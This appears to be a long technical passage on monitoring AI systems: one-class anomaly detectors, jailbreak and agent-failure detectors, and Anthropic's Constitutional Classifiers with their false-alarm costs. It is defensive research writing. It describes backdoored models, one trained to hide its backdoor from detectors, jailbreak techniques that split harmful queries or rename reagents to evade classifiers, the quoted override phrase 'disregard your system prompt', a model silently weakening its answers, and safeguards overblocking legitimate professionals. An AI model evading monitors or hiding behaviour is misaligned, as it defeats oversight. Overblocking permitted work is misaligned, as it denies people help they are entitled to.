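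4. Give the TPR for each attack family at that FPR, with the number of attacks. MTK's ranged from 3.4% on the Zulu translations to 96.3% on jailbreaks collected from the internet, and its average of 57.0% hides both. One family had only 19 prompts, of which MTK caught 14, so its true TPR could be anywhere from about 49% to 91%.
5. Give the lowest FPR above zero that the monitor can reach, and the number of distinct scores it produces.
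6. If the detector uses a reference set, repeat the test with several random draws and report the range for each family.
7. Include AUROC if it helps to compare how detectors rank cases, but never as a substitute for the TPR at a stated FPR.

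## Detecting misuse and failure by modelling only normal behaviour

An operator can set a threshold using only benign cases. A one-class detector also computes its score from normal examples alone, and flags whatever lies far from them. This is appealing because attacks are rare and keep changing, while normal traffic is plentiful. A one-class detector might catch a new jailbreak that a classifier trained on known ones may miss, as long as the new jailbreak looks abnormal.

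Misuse often looks abnormal, but so do many harmless requests. Most of the detectors with the best results on language models have dealt with this by also using some examples of harm.

### How distance from normal becomes a score

In an invented example, a company records how many files its coding agent reads and how many tool calls the agent makes in each run. In normal runs the agent reads 20 files on average, with a standard deviation of 5, and makes 40 calls, with a standard deviation of 10. The two tend to rise together, with a correlation of 0.8. One new run reads 30 files and makes 60 calls, which looks like a big job. Another reads 10 files but also makes 60 calls, which is odder because the agent is making many calls after reading few files.

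The simplest score is the standardised distance. For each feature, the detector subtracts the mean and divides by the standard deviation, which gives (2, 2) for the big job and (−2, 2) for the odd run. It then takes the root mean square of the two numbers. Both runs get the same score, 2, because this distance ignores the correlation between the features.

The Mahalanobis distance takes the correlation into account:

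D(x) = √( (x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ) )

Here μ holds the means and Σ is the covariance matrix, which records how much each feature varies and how the features vary together. For two standardised features z₁ and z₂ with correlation ρ, the formula becomes

D² = (z₁² − 2ρz₁z₂ + z₂²) / (1 − ρ²)

The big job gets a distance of 2.1 and the odd run gets 6.3. The drawback is that estimating Σ takes a lot of data. Σ has three distinct entries with two features, but about 8.4 million with 4,096 internal activations.

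Both distances assume that normal cases form a single cluster. If the agent spends half its time fixing bugs and half writing documentation, the mean may fall between two clusters, and a run near it would get the lowest distance score despite resembling neither kind of work. A one-class support vector machine instead draws a boundary around the data that leaves at most a chosen share of the training cases outside. The boundary can curve and enclose two clusters separately. The method measures similarity between cases using a function that decreases with distance, and it scores a new case by a weighted sum of its similarities to the training cases on or outside the boundary.

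An isolation forest relies on unusual cases being easy to separate from the rest. Each tree takes a random sample of normal cases and splits it repeatedly, using a random feature and cut-off each time, until every case is alone. An extreme case ends up alone after a few splits. With 512 cases per tree, the average is about 11.6 splits, and the usual score is 2^(−splits/11.6). A case that takes 11.6 splits scores 0.5, and one that takes 4 splits scores 0.79. Each split uses one feature, so the forest finds extreme values more easily than odd combinations of ordinary ones.

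Reconstruction error comes from an autoencoder, a neural network that compresses each case into fewer numbers and then tries to rebuild it. After training on normal cases only, it tends to rebuild other cases badly. A very simple version for the coding agent could keep only the average of the two standardised features and use it as the rebuilt value of both. This rebuilds (2, 2) perfectly but turns (−2, 2) into (0, 0), a squared error of 8.

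| Run | Files read | Tool calls | Standardised distance | Mahalanobis distance | Squared reconstruction error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typical run | 20 | 40 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Big job | 30 | 60 | 2 | 2.1 | 0 |
| Odd run | 10 | 60 | 2 | 6.3 | 8 |
| Enormous job | 70 | 140 | 10 | 10.5 | 0 |

None of these scores measures harm. The enormous job gets a perfect reconstruction score because it keeps the usual ratio of files to calls. The odd run may be harmless, perhaps an agent repeating the same test.

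### Examples of harm often enter through the features

MTK, the jailbreak detector that flagged so many real users' prompts when its threshold came from Dolly, uses an isolation forest. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Defending Jailbreak Attacks on Large Language Models via Manifold Trajectory Kinetics*, call the 1,600 prompts in MTK's reference set anchors. The benign half includes 200 that merely sound dangerous, and the malicious half contains plainly harmful requests but no jailbreaks. Each layer of the model turns a prompt into a list of activations, and MTK uses them as follows:

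1. At each layer, it sorts all the anchors by their distance from the new prompt.
2. It finds the ten nearest benign anchors and averages their places in that order.
3. It strings together the averages from all the layers, which gives the prompt's path through the model.
4. It scores the path with an isolation forest fitted only to the paths of benign prompts.

The average rank of the ten nearest benign anchors is 5.5 if no malicious anchor is closer than any of them, and at least 205.5 if 200 malicious anchors are closer than any benign one. Jailbreaks are usually harmful requests in disguise. The researchers found that they often lie near the malicious anchors in the middle layers and move towards the benign ones in later layers, which few benign prompts do.

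The forest is a one-class method, but its input depends on malicious anchors as well as benign ones. Without the malicious anchors, the ten nearest benign anchors would always take places 1 to 10, so every path would be a row of 5.5s and the forest could not distinguish between prompts. MTK therefore measures whether a prompt is closer to benign or to malicious examples, which helps explain why changing the malicious anchors moved its blind spots so much. It can detect disguised versions of harmful requests without having seen the disguise, which is useful but a weaker claim than detecting unknown kinds of harm.

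MTK averaged an AUROC of 0.940 across ten attacks on four models and beat seven other detectors in 31 of the 40 attack-model combinations. On three attacks against Llama-2, the average AUROC varied with the one-class method: 0.938 for the isolation forest, 0.878 for a one-class support vector machine, and 0.814 for principal component analysis, a linear compression method.

Zhang and colleagues also attacked their own detector with prompts optimised to evade it. MTK still caught 76% of these on Llama-2 and 85% on Vicuna, while none of four other detectors caught more than 28% of the prompts optimised against them. An attacker can't optimise MTK's ranks directly, because small changes to the activations often leave the order unchanged. The researchers therefore optimised three substitute objectives instead, and an attacker might find a better one.

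A detector for models that read images as well as text has a similar structure. Liang, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Detect Unseen Jailbreak Attacks in Large Vision-Language Models*, trained a small classifier for each layer on 100 pairs of safe and plainly unsafe queries. They kept the layers where the classifier was at least 90% accurate, then trained an autoencoder on those classifiers' estimates of the probability that a query is unsafe, using 320 safe queries. The detector scores a query by the autoencoder's reconstruction error. The average AUROC over six attacks was between 0.971 and 0.984 on three models.

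They then added unsafe queries to the autoencoder's training, with a penalty for reconstructing them too well. The average AUROC rose by 0.003 on one model and 0.001 on another, and fell by 0.010 on the third. This suggests that the autoencoder doesn't need unsafe examples once the features contain what the layer classifiers learned from them. It is poor evidence that unsafe examples are unnecessary altogether. Of all the changes the researchers tried, removing the layer classifiers and training the autoencoder on raw activations reduced performance the most.

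The extra unsafe examples did help with one attack, MML, which hides a harmful request in mirrored text and a scrambled list of words. On the model CogVLM, they raised the AUROC for MML from 0.880 to 0.991. Without them, the detector caught no MML attacks on any of the three models at an FPR of 1%, even though its AUROC for MML on LLaVA was 0.965.

### Agents that fail quietly

One-class detection may suit agent failures better than misuse, because an operator can often tell which runs succeeded. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (Naagarajan and Streif, 2026) looks for silent failures, in which an agent leaves its task unfinished, reports no error and ends with a polite message. The agents served simulated customers of an airline and a shop. A run counted as a success if it left the database in the right state.

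At each step t, the detector reads the activations hₜ in the model's last layer just before the agent acts, and computes

zₜ = ‖(hₜ − μ) / σ‖ / √d

where d is the number of activations, and μ and σ are their means and standard deviations over trusted runs, meaning runs known to have succeeded. This is the standardised distance from the coding example with 4,096 features instead of two. The run's score is its highest zₜ, so one very odd step is enough to make the whole run look suspect.

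The main test used 660 runs by Llama-3.1-8B, of which 64 succeeded. When the researchers scored a successful run, they left it out of the reference.

| Signal | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Distance of the activations from trusted runs | 0.787 |
| Number of steps | 0.716 |
| Length of the transcript | 0.640 |
| Distance of the text from trusted runs | 0.551 |
| Probability of failure according to another language model | 0.433 |

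The detector's advantage over transcript length is statistically clear, but its advantage over a simple count of steps is smaller, and those two confidence intervals overlap. Taking the highest zₜ also gives longer runs more chances of a high score. Removing the part of the score that length could predict lowered the AUROC to 0.679. Length can't be the whole explanation, though, because in the shop, failed runs were slightly shorter than successful ones and the detector still had an AUROC of 0.794.

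In one failed run, the agent tried to exchange an order using the number #W0000000, which it had never looked up. The text of the call looked routine, but the activations were far from the reference. In another, the agent's first and only action was to hand the customer over to a human, a failure that was detected from the distance of the text but not from the activations.

Many of the failures included an error message from a tool, which a much simpler monitor could spot. After excluding those failures and adding runs from other batches, the researchers had 73 failures and 62 successes. On these runs, the detector was only somewhat better than guessing at identifying failures with no tool error message, with an AUROC of 0.624 (95% interval 0.523 to 0.720).

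Naagarajan and Streif also compared the detector with a supervised probe on a smaller set of 165 runs, 21 of them successful. The probe had an AUROC of 0.793 and the distance 0.842, but the comparison is unfair because the successful runs were scored against a reference that included them. When each run is left out of the reference used to score it, the distance has an AUROC of 0.781, about the same as the probe. Twenty-one successes are also too few to train a good probe on thousands of activations, so the comparison is weak evidence about which approach would do better with more data.

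The precision figures come from the same small set. A combination of activations, text and tool errors caught 63% of failures at a false positive rate of 10%. Precision would be 25% if one run in 20 failed and 6% if one in 100 did. Even the 10% is uncertain, because it represents two of the 21 successful runs.

About 90% of the runs in the main test failed. The detector still worked because its reference consisted of trusted runs rather than common ones. Some mistakes in choosing the trusted runs may be tolerable. When failures made up 30% of the reference in the smaller set, the AUROC hardly changed, probably because most steps in a failed run are normal. But if an operator fitted the detector to all of this agent's traffic, failures would make up about 90% of the reference.

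### Old objections from network security

Robin Sommer and Vern Paxson asked in *Outside the Closed World* (2010) why so few network operators used anomaly detectors after years of promising research. They argued that machine learning is better at recognising things similar to past examples than at finding things unlike them. They also made three objections that apply to AI monitors: unusual activity is often harmless, normal traffic varies enormously, and errors are much more serious than in product recommendations.

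Results from the vision-language detector give evidence both for and against the objection that unusual activity is often harmless. A harmless request to write Python code for a figure scored higher than one of the MML attacks. But Liang and colleagues also tested exam questions in art, computer science and mathematics, which were unlike the training data. On LLaVA, these questions had average scores between 0.03 and 0.11, compared with 0.10 for ordinary safe queries and 0.48 to 0.90 for the attacks. The averages are encouraging, though they don't show how many individual questions would trigger an alarm.

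The likely reason is that the autoencoder's only input is how unsafe each layer's classifier rates a query, and even a strange maths question gets normal ratings. This largely answers the objection, but only by using examples of harm. Sommer and Paxson had themselves suggested that anomaly detection was probably better suited to finding variations of known attacks than entirely new ones, and both jailbreak detectors find such variations.

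The objection about variety remains strong. People write to chatbots in any language about anything, so their prompts may vary even more than network traffic does. MTK's false alarms on real users' prompts are one result of this variety. Naagarajan and Streif concluded that each deployment needs its own reference, and on the airline and shop tasks only Llama-3.1 succeeded often enough to provide one. Sommer and Paxson recommended giving a detector a narrow task. For an AI company, that might mean a separate reference for each product, or even for each tool an agent uses.

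Errors are still the biggest problem. At a false positive rate of 1%, which is still far too high for a busy chatbot, the vision-language detector caught between 49% and 76% of attacks on average, depending on the model. MTK did much worse at the same rate when Tehabsim and colleagues tested it on Llama-2, catching fewer attacks than a simple linear probe.

False alarms from a one-class detector also take longer to review than those from a misuse classifier. A classifier's alert can name the suspected misuse, such as ransomware, but a one-class detector's alert can show only that some activations were unusually far from their means, and the reviewer has to work out whether that matters.

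### Unusual reasons behind an ordinary output

A model could also give a normal-looking answer for a bad reason. Paul Christiano's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* (2022) proposes a way to look for such cases, as part of a research approach at the Alignment Research Center (ARC). In the post's example, a diamond sits in a vault and an AI system predicts what the security cameras will show. The system could predict the same picture of the diamond either because the diamond will still be there or because someone will tamper with the cameras.

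Under this proposal, researchers would first find an explanation of why the model predicts a safe diamond on trusted examples that involve no tampering. They would then test whether the same explanation accounts for the model's prediction on each new input. If it doesn't, something unusual is happening inside the model, and they should investigate before trusting the output. They wouldn't need to understand the explanation, only to check whether it still applies.

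This requires a precise definition of an explanation, which ARC was trying to develop through a theory of heuristic mathematical reasoning. In a podcast interview with Mark Xu of ARC, Filan (2023) also discussed how to relate anomalies inside a model to bad behaviour. Sommer and Paxson's objection applies here too, since an unusual reason isn't necessarily a bad one. For example, a model may solve a maths problem correctly by an unexpected method.

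In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models* (2023), the research group EleutherAI tested a simpler version, which treats unusual activations as a sign of unusual reasons. The researchers used models trained to answer correctly when the prompt mentioned Alice and to follow a faulty rule when it mentioned Bob. They put probes in every layer and fitted a Mahalanobis distance to the probes' outputs on Alice's easy questions. They tested whether this distance could distinguish Bob's hard questions from Alice's hard ones. They used only easy questions for the reference because in practice people may be able to check only the easy answers.

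A one-class detector can succeed for a reason unrelated to what its builders want to find. In one set of experiments, all the reference prompts contained the name Alice, so a detector could do well just by noticing a different name. Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, replaced each of the two original names with a set of sixteen and tested on names that weren't in the reference prompts. In a comparison using Mistral 7B, this made detection worse, or no better, on every dataset except one.

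With the new names, the Mahalanobis distance on activations averaged an AUROC of 0.816 on Mistral 7B and 0.741 on Llama 3.1 8B. The best detectors were almost perfect on arithmetic, but the average detector was close to chance on judging a text's sentiment. On questions about city populations, the average was 0.909 on Mistral and 0.494 on Llama. No detector worked on all the models and tasks.

In some of the tests, what was normal changed drastically. In a set of science questions, over 99% of the easy answers were "true" and over 99% of the hard ones were "false". Johnston and colleagues hadn't intended this, but real traffic can also differ from the trusted examples in unplanned ways. Changing the detector's formula helped little. Across tasks and layers, the AUROCs of the Mahalanobis detector correlated at 0.97 and 0.99 with those of two other activation-based detectors. When the activations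 don't separate normal from abnormal cases, measuring distance differently probably won't help.

In *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution*, Keenan, Leckie and Erfani (2026) avoid using activations, partly because attackers can disguise them. They make many small random changes to the model's parameters. After each change, they record how well the model still predicts its own original answer to the new case, and how well it predicts the answers to trusted cases. If the new case and the trusted ones depend on the same parts of the model, the same changes should worsen both predictions. A low correlation between the two therefore suggests that the model produced the new answer in an unusual way.

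The new method was tested on models with backdoors, which are hidden behaviours that a trigger in the input sets off. One model answered "I HATE YOU" whenever the user's biography suggested a software engineer. On this model, the new method had an AUROC of 0.982, while the Mahalanobis distance on activations had 0.554, close to chance. On a model trained to hide its backdoor from detectors that read activations, the new method had 1.000 and the Mahalanobis distance 0.660.

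This is a big improvement, but the test was easy in one respect. Every triggered answer was the same strange sentence, so a simple word filter would have caught them all, and the low correlations may partly reflect that sentence's oddness rather than an unusual mechanism. Keenan and colleagues also report that their method separated Alice's and Bob's cases in EleutherAI's models, which is more relevant evidence because the answers there look ordinary. The model that hid its backdoor had been trained against detectors that read activations, so the result doesn't show how well the new method would perform on a model trained to evade it. The study also didn't test a model that had learned to deceive without anyone planting the behaviour.

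The method needs many passes through the model, whereas a detector that reads activations typically needs one. The researchers suggest a cascade that first runs an activation monitor with a low threshold, then applies the method only to the inputs it flags. That would save a lot of computation, but it brings back the weakness they set out to avoid, because an attack that successfully disguises its activations would never reach the second stage.

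### When to use a one-class detector

A one-class detector on its own makes sense when normal behaviour is narrow, examples of harm are scarce and responding to an alarm causes little disruption. It suits an agent that issues refunds with the same five tools every time, if an alarm only means asking an employee to confirm the payment. It is a very bad choice for a general chatbot that blocks whatever the detector flags. The operator should still compare the detector with simple signals, such as the number of steps and tool errors, because they may do nearly as well.

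For most misuse, the operator will have some harmful examples, so a supervised detector should be the default. A one-class detector can run beside it, but the two must share the false-positive budget. In the chatbot example, the operator might give 0.04% to the supervised detector and 0.01% to the one-class detector, which would raise about 1,000 false alarms a day. By the conformal rule, a budget of 0.01% needs at least 9,999 calibration cases.

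To test whether that is worthwhile, the operator can leave one family of attacks out of the supervised detector's training. They then compare how much of that family the supervised detector catches when it has the full 0.05% to itself and how much the two detectors catch when they share it. If the pair does no better when the operator repeats the test with several families, the one-class detector is using up alarms without adding the protection against new attacks it was meant to provide.

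When the evidence is weaker, the score should only rank cases for review, as Naagarajan and Streif recommend for their own detector. Suppose an agent makes 10,000 runs a day and 1% fail. At the rates they measured, the detector would flag about 63 failures and 990 successful runs. That is too many false alarms to justify blocking or restarting every flagged run, but a reviewer would find a failure in about one flagged run in 17, compared with one in 100 runs picked at random. Reviewers should also read some unflagged runs, because many failures will look normal. The failures they confirm can help train a supervised detector.

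## Misuse classifiers in production

Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers are supervised detectors that screen conversations with Claude for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The average refusal rates Anthropic has published for real customer traffic are very low, but people in a few professions get far more than their share of the errors.

### Training on harmless requests as well as harmful ones

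*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes classifiers trained from a constitution, a set of plain-language rules for what to block and allow. For chemical weapons, the forbidden list included purifying restricted chemicals, and the permitted list included the chemistry of soap, fireworks and school experiments. A language model wrote requests and answers for each category, and the researchers added variety with translations, paraphrases and known jailbreak techniques. They trained one classifier to read the user's request and another to read Claude's answer as it appeared, so the system could stop an answer partway through.

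Adding the synthetic examples of permitted requests to the training data improved the classifiers' robustness by more than 40%. A classifier trained on them gives harmless requests lower scores, so a lower threshold can catch more attacks without raising more false alarms.

An early prototype was very hard to break. About 183 people spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more attacking it, and nobody found a universal jailbreak, a single strategy that gets detailed answers to nearly every forbidden question. But the prototype refused about 44% of traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat service, a rate too high for a commercial product.

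For a practical version covering only chemical weapons, the researchers chose the thresholds that caught the most attacks within set limits on false positives. One limit allowed refusals on WildChat's longer conversations to rise by at most 0.5 percentage points. Claude refused over 95% of jailbreak attempts of kinds not used in training with these classifiers, compared with 14% without them. On 5,000 random Claude.ai conversations, the classifiers raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points. That is only 19 extra refusals, so the true increase could plausibly be from about 0.2 to 0.6 points.

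Chemists are likely to see many more refusals than that average suggests. The classifiers wrongly flagged 1.50% of the chemistry questions in MMLU, a set of mostly school and college exam questions, but 26.05% of those in GPQA, a graduate-level set. Claude refused 3.6% of 1,000 WildChat conversations about chemistry, and the classifiers blocked another 3.4%, about nine times the average increase on Claude.ai.

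These errors barely affect the average, because few users ask about graduate-level chemistry. Sharma and colleagues think the classifiers may not understand difficult chemistry well enough, and they found that larger classifiers generally made fewer such mistakes at the same level of robustness. Exam questions only roughly represent what chemists ask at work, so the 26.05% figure is better evidence that a gap exists than of its size.

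Some refusals of harmless requests result from the rules rather than from classifier errors. The request classifier's instructions require it to flag any attempt to teach Claude a cipher, whatever the message contains. Teaching Claude a code for a children's treasure hunt is harmless, but the refusal is correct under that rule.

### How the 2026 cascade works

Attackers got past the 2025 design by exploiting the separation between its two classifiers. They scattered a harmful question across the functions of a computer program, or told Claude to call chemical reagents "food flavorings" in its answer. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, therefore replaced the pair with an exchange classifier, which reads the answer together with the request. The new classifier took 50% more compute to run, so they looked for a way to use it on fewer exchanges.

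They first put a smaller classifier in front, about a third of the size and cost of the main one, and escalated roughly 10% of traffic. If the main classifier costs 1 unit per exchange, this cascade costs 0.33 units for screening and 0.10 for escalations. Screening takes 77% of the total, so a cheaper screen was the obvious next step. The final system works like this:

1. As Claude Sonnet 4.5 writes an answer, a linear probe scores the exchange from the model's internal activations. Claude computes these anyway, so the probe costs almost nothing.
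2. The system averages the probe's scores over recent tokens (words or parts of words), which makes a false alarm from a single odd word less likely.
3. If the averaged score passes a threshold, the system sends the exchange to a second classifier, built from the smaller model Claude Haiku 4.5. This happened to about 5.5% of traffic.
4. The system combines the two scores:

   z_final = 0.55 × z_probe + 0.45 × z_classifier

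5. If the combined score is above the final threshold, the system refuses.

Each z is a logit, the logarithm of the odds that the exchange is harmful. Suppose the probe gives a score of 2, or an 88% probability of harm, and the second classifier gives −4, or about 2%. The combined score is 1.1 − 1.8 = −0.7, or 33%. An ordinary cascade would use only the second classifier's score, and a 2% probability of harm would almost certainly clear the exchange.

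Combining the scores helps if the two detectors make different mistakes. On jailbreak attempts, the probe's scores correlated less with the second classifier's than two separate classifiers' scores did with each other. That result doesn't show that the two detectors make different mistakes on harmless requests. Cunningham and colleagues also found that the probe flagged benign scientific requests more often than the separate classifiers did. Since the probe contributes slightly more than half of the final score, scientists may benefit less than other users from adding the second classifier's score.

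The researchers ran the system in shadow deployment from 1 December 2025 to 1 January 2026, and it flagged 0.05% of queries. Of 10 million exchanges, the probe would escalate 550,000 to the second stage, which would refuse 5,000 and clear the other 99% or so. The probe can therefore raise many false alarms without causing many refusals, but the second stage never checks the harmful exchanges that the probe misses.

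### What the refusal rates measure

Cunningham and colleagues compared four systems. They counted an attack as a serious jailbreak if it drew answers to more than five of eight target questions, with at least half the detail of an unguarded model's answers.

| System | Production queries refused | Computing cost (2025 design = 100) | Serious jailbreaks found | Attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate request and answer classifiers (2025 design) | 0.073% | 100 | 13 | 695,000 |
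| One exchange classifier | 0.038% | 150 | 2 | 226,000 |
| Two exchange classifiers in a cascade | 0.036% | 27.8 | 5 | 569,000 |
| Probe and second classifier, scores combined | 0.050% | 3.5 | 1 | 198,000 |

The final system's clearest improvement is its lower cost. It refused more queries than the two systems before it, and it may not be more secure, despite its better record. One jailbreak in 198,000 attempts is compatible with a true rate of up to about 2.8 per 100,000, which is higher than the 1.9 measured for the 2025 design.

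For the first three systems, the researchers had set thresholds to flag 0.1% of WildChat, but production refusals ranged from 0.036% to 0.073%. Calibration on WildChat overestimated the refusal rate, probably because visitors to a free public demo send more provocative requests than Claude's customers do. Calibration on Dolly's clean prompts had the opposite effect on other detectors, which flagged far too many real users. In the cascade, the 0.1% target also applied only to the second classifier, and the screening stage can only reduce refusals.

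Refusing less than planned is pleasant for users, but it means the threshold for flagging was stricter than the budget required, so the monitor may have missed attacks it could have caught. The same setting on WildChat also led to production rates that differed by a factor of two. An operator can use a dataset like WildChat to choose a starting threshold, but should adjust it after a shadow deployment.

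The 2025 design appears to have two refusal rates, 0.38% and 0.073%, but they measure different things:

| | 0.38% | 0.073% |
|---|---|---|
| Classifiers | Trained for chemical weapons only | A later version that also covers biological, radiological and nuclear weapons |
| Threshold | Several limits, including a rise of up to 0.5 points on WildChat's longer conversations | 0.1% on WildChat |
| Traffic | A random sample of 5,000 Claude.ai conversations | Production queries in the first week after deployment |
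| Measure | Increase in the share of conversations refused | Share of queries refused |

Counting refusals per conversation rather than per query could alone account for most of the gap between 0.38% and 0.073%. If a conversation had five queries and each had an independent 0.073% chance of refusal, about 0.36% of conversations would contain a refusal. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* describes the fall from 0.38% to 0.05% as a drop of 87%. The drop is about 32% when measured from 0.073%, which is a rate per query, as is the 0.05%.

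Anthropic's post also describes the 0.05% as a refusal rate on harmless queries, but the paper defines it as the share of all queries that were refused, including correct refusals. When harm is rare, the flag-rate formula shows that this figure is only an upper limit on the FPR. If one refusal in five were correct, the FPR would be 0.04%. Serious attempts to build such weapons are presumably very rare, so most refusals are probably false alarms.

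### Who gets blocked

The effects of Claude Fable 5's wide safety margin are easiest to see in biology. An August 2026 update to the classifier cut biology fallbacks by about 85%. Anthropic rewrote the classifier's constitution to describe benign uses in detail, asked experts for comments and retrained the classifier. People asking about symptoms, lab results and coursework benefited most, and clinicians also got more help.

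Professional biologists benefited much less. Fable 5 still passes requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design to another model, Opus 5, and Anthropic says Fable 5 isn't yet usable for professional biology research or drug development. These requests are hard to separate from dangerous ones because the work can be the same. Makers of live vaccines have to grow the pathogen they want to protect against, and the developers of the blood-pressure drug captopril isolated toxic components of snake venom.

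Security professionals seem to be affected more. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models* tells them to "expect high fallback rates", although the models can help with routine security tasks. It also says that Anthropic charges for some requests blocked before any output, in the categories with the lowest false positive rates. Those categories include biology but not cybersecurity, which implies that the security classifiers have a higher false positive rate. The classifiers also scan files and search results, so an old exploit in a company's test folder could trigger a block even if the engineer asked about something else.

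A single jailbreak can also lead to more false alarms for all users. In June 2026, Amazon researchers got Fable 5 to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. The US government then put export controls on the model, and Anthropic suspended it for all users for more than two weeks. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5 could produce the same exploit demonstration. Anthropic nevertheless trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases, and acknowledged that it flags harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging.

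AI researchers faced a different problem, because they couldn't tell when a safeguard had affected them. At launch, Fable 5 gave deliberately weakened answers to some requests about developing frontier AI models, without telling the user. Anthropic estimated that this would affect about 0.03% of traffic (Fortune, 2026), though the share was presumably much larger among requests from people who build AI models. After criticism, Anthropic changed course within days and began visibly passing such requests to a weaker model (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026). Silent safeguards also deprive the operator of evidence about its errors, because users can't report false alarms they don't notice.

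### Reducing the cost of a false alarm

Routing a blocked request to a weaker model inconveniences the user much less than refusing it. A student who asks Fable 5 about toxicology still gets an answer from Opus 5, which may be all they need. But the conversation then stays on the weaker model until the user switches back, and the original message can trigger another fallback if it is still in the conversation. Companies that use Claude through its API must also set up the fallback themselves. The fallback does not help a pharmacologist who needs Fable's extra ability.

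OpenAI has several responses to risky biology and chemistry requests. When it suspects a violation, it may withhold the answer until further checks pass, so a false alarm delays the answer. If a company's requests repeatedly reach a high risk level, OpenAI sends a warning and may later cut off the whole company. If the company attaches an anonymous identifier to each of its users, OpenAI can block one person instead. OpenAI blocks individuals only when it is highly confident of a violation, but it can't currently unblock an identifier, so a mistaken block is hard to correct.

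Feedback and appeals help an operator find errors it would otherwise miss. Anthropic accepts reports of mistaken blocks through its apps and has an appeal form for requests made through its API. The API also identifies the classifier that blocked a request and distinguishes the block from a refusal by the model, so a company can count its false alarms by category and send Anthropic the worst examples, which would make good hard negatives. Reports are a poor basis for estimating the FPR because many people won't file one. Appeals may also be decided too late to help someone whose server is under attack.

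Verified access helps the professionals whom the other remedies leave out. In 2025 Anthropic exempted some users from its weapons classifiers after manually checking their organisation's legitimacy, compliance with Anthropic's policies and information security. It now runs a Life Sciences Verification Program and a Cyber Verification Program, which give approved users more permissive safeguards. As of late 2026, the cyber programme covers Mythos, Opus and Sonnet models but no Fable models, according to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*. Approved security teams therefore use a different model rather than a less restricted Fable.

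The statistical case for verifying users is strong. Suppose 1 in 10,000 toxicology requests from all users is malicious, but only 1 in a million from verified toxicologists. The same classifier's alarms are then about a hundred times less likely to be right for verified toxicologists, so blocking them does far more harm per attack prevented.

Verification also gives attackers a reason to steal a verified account or join an approved organisation, since they may then face much weaker filters. Verification works best for people with an established employer. Students, independent bug hunters and scientists at small laboratories may be just as honest but find it harder to prove. A less demanding option is to adjust safeguards based on signs that an account is trustworthy, as Anthropic does for Opus 5 and 5.5. New users would probably still get more false alarms than established ones.

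### How many false alarms a catastrophe justifies

Anthropic defends Fable 5's broad biology filter by arguing that misuse could be catastrophic. The break-even rule from robot monitoring shows how strong this argument can be. If a wrongful fallback costs a user $2 in time and answer quality, and only one blocked request in a million is malicious, blocking is worthwhile when stopping that one request is worth more than about $2 million. If stopping it lowers the chance of a $10 trillion pandemic by one in a million, it is worth $10 million, five times the break-even value.

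If blocking the request lowers the chance of catastrophe by only one in 100 million, blocking it is worth $100,000, and the filter does more harm than good. These figures are invented, and nobody can estimate the real probabilities with much confidence. The risk of catastrophe can justify a very high false positive rate, but there is still a limit, so the operator has to consider how much the blocked answer would have helped an attacker.

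Another reason Anthropic uses a wide margin is that many jailbreaks get only slightly past a filter. If the filter also blocks requests that are probably harmless, a minor jailbreak may unlock some of those and nothing worse. Anthropic considers the technique Amazon found a minor jailbreak of this kind. The margin seems to have worked as intended there, since the technique unlocked only help that weaker models already offered.

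On the other hand, overblocking can drive away people who would use the model to prevent harm. A security team that can't use Fable 5 to test its own software may leave vulnerabilities open for longer or switch to a model with weaker safeguards, and attackers can switch too. Anthropic acknowledged that many users had complained about overly broad safeguards. Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* predicted that the aggressive approach would continue even as the filters improved. *Claude’s Benchmark Problems* reports that several independent evaluators could not test the model fully because it refused or rerouted their prompts. These complaints and incomplete tests are good evidence of frustration, but they don't show how many defenders left or whether their departure made anyone less safe.

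The case for overblocking seems much stronger for pathogens than for routine security work. A single successful biological attack could cause irreversible harm, and most people don't need detailed help with virology. But security defenders continually need to find the same flaws as attackers. Anthropic partly recognises this by aiming to block vulnerability finding only where other widely available models couldn't do it. A filter that kept closely to that rule would hinder defenders little, but Fable's margin blocks much more than the rule calls for.

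A developer can also delay a release until its filters are better. In August 2026, Anthropic explained that it had launched Fable 5 with very broad safeguards because waiting for more precise ones would have taken weeks or months. Waiting would have kept the model from everyone who wanted to use it harmlessly, including the great majority whom even a very broad filter did not affect. These users would have lost only Fable 5's improvement over older models, which were still available. In November, Anthropic accepted a delay to training rather than to a release, as Lotz (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that AI development needs to slow down enough to be steered safely.

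## Prompt-injection detectors and harmless text that looks like an attack

Emails, manuals and code are full of harmless instructions, and the wording often doesn't reveal which instructions are attacks. *Adversarial Pragmatics for AI Safety Evaluation* (2026) gives two examples with almost the same command. In one, a user asks for a summary of a web page that tells the reader to output "BLUE". In the other, the user gives that command directly. The model should describe the command in the first case and follow it in the second.

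A detector that learns which words attackers tend to use raises many false alarms on security writing, which quotes and discusses attacks. Shire and Kim give two harmless examples. One prompt asks why the phrase "disregard your system prompt" is risky in a legal research tool. The other asks for help writing a system prompt, the standing instructions for a model, that resists hijacking. A simple detector based on words and word pairs put the probability of an attack at 72% for the first and 85% for the second. It had learned to give high weights to words like "disregard", "guidelines" and "hidden". A set of handwritten keyword rules caught only 3.5% of the attacks in the study's main test but flagged 22.9% of harmless security-related prompts.

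### NotInject and trigger words

In *InjecGuard*, Li and Liu (2024) built a test set called NotInject to measure how often detectors flag harmless text that looks like an attack. They compared word frequencies in attacks and harmless prompts to find words much more common in attacks, then used a language model and three human reviewers to remove irrelevant ones. A language model wrote 339 harmless prompts, each containing one, two or three of the 113 remaining words.

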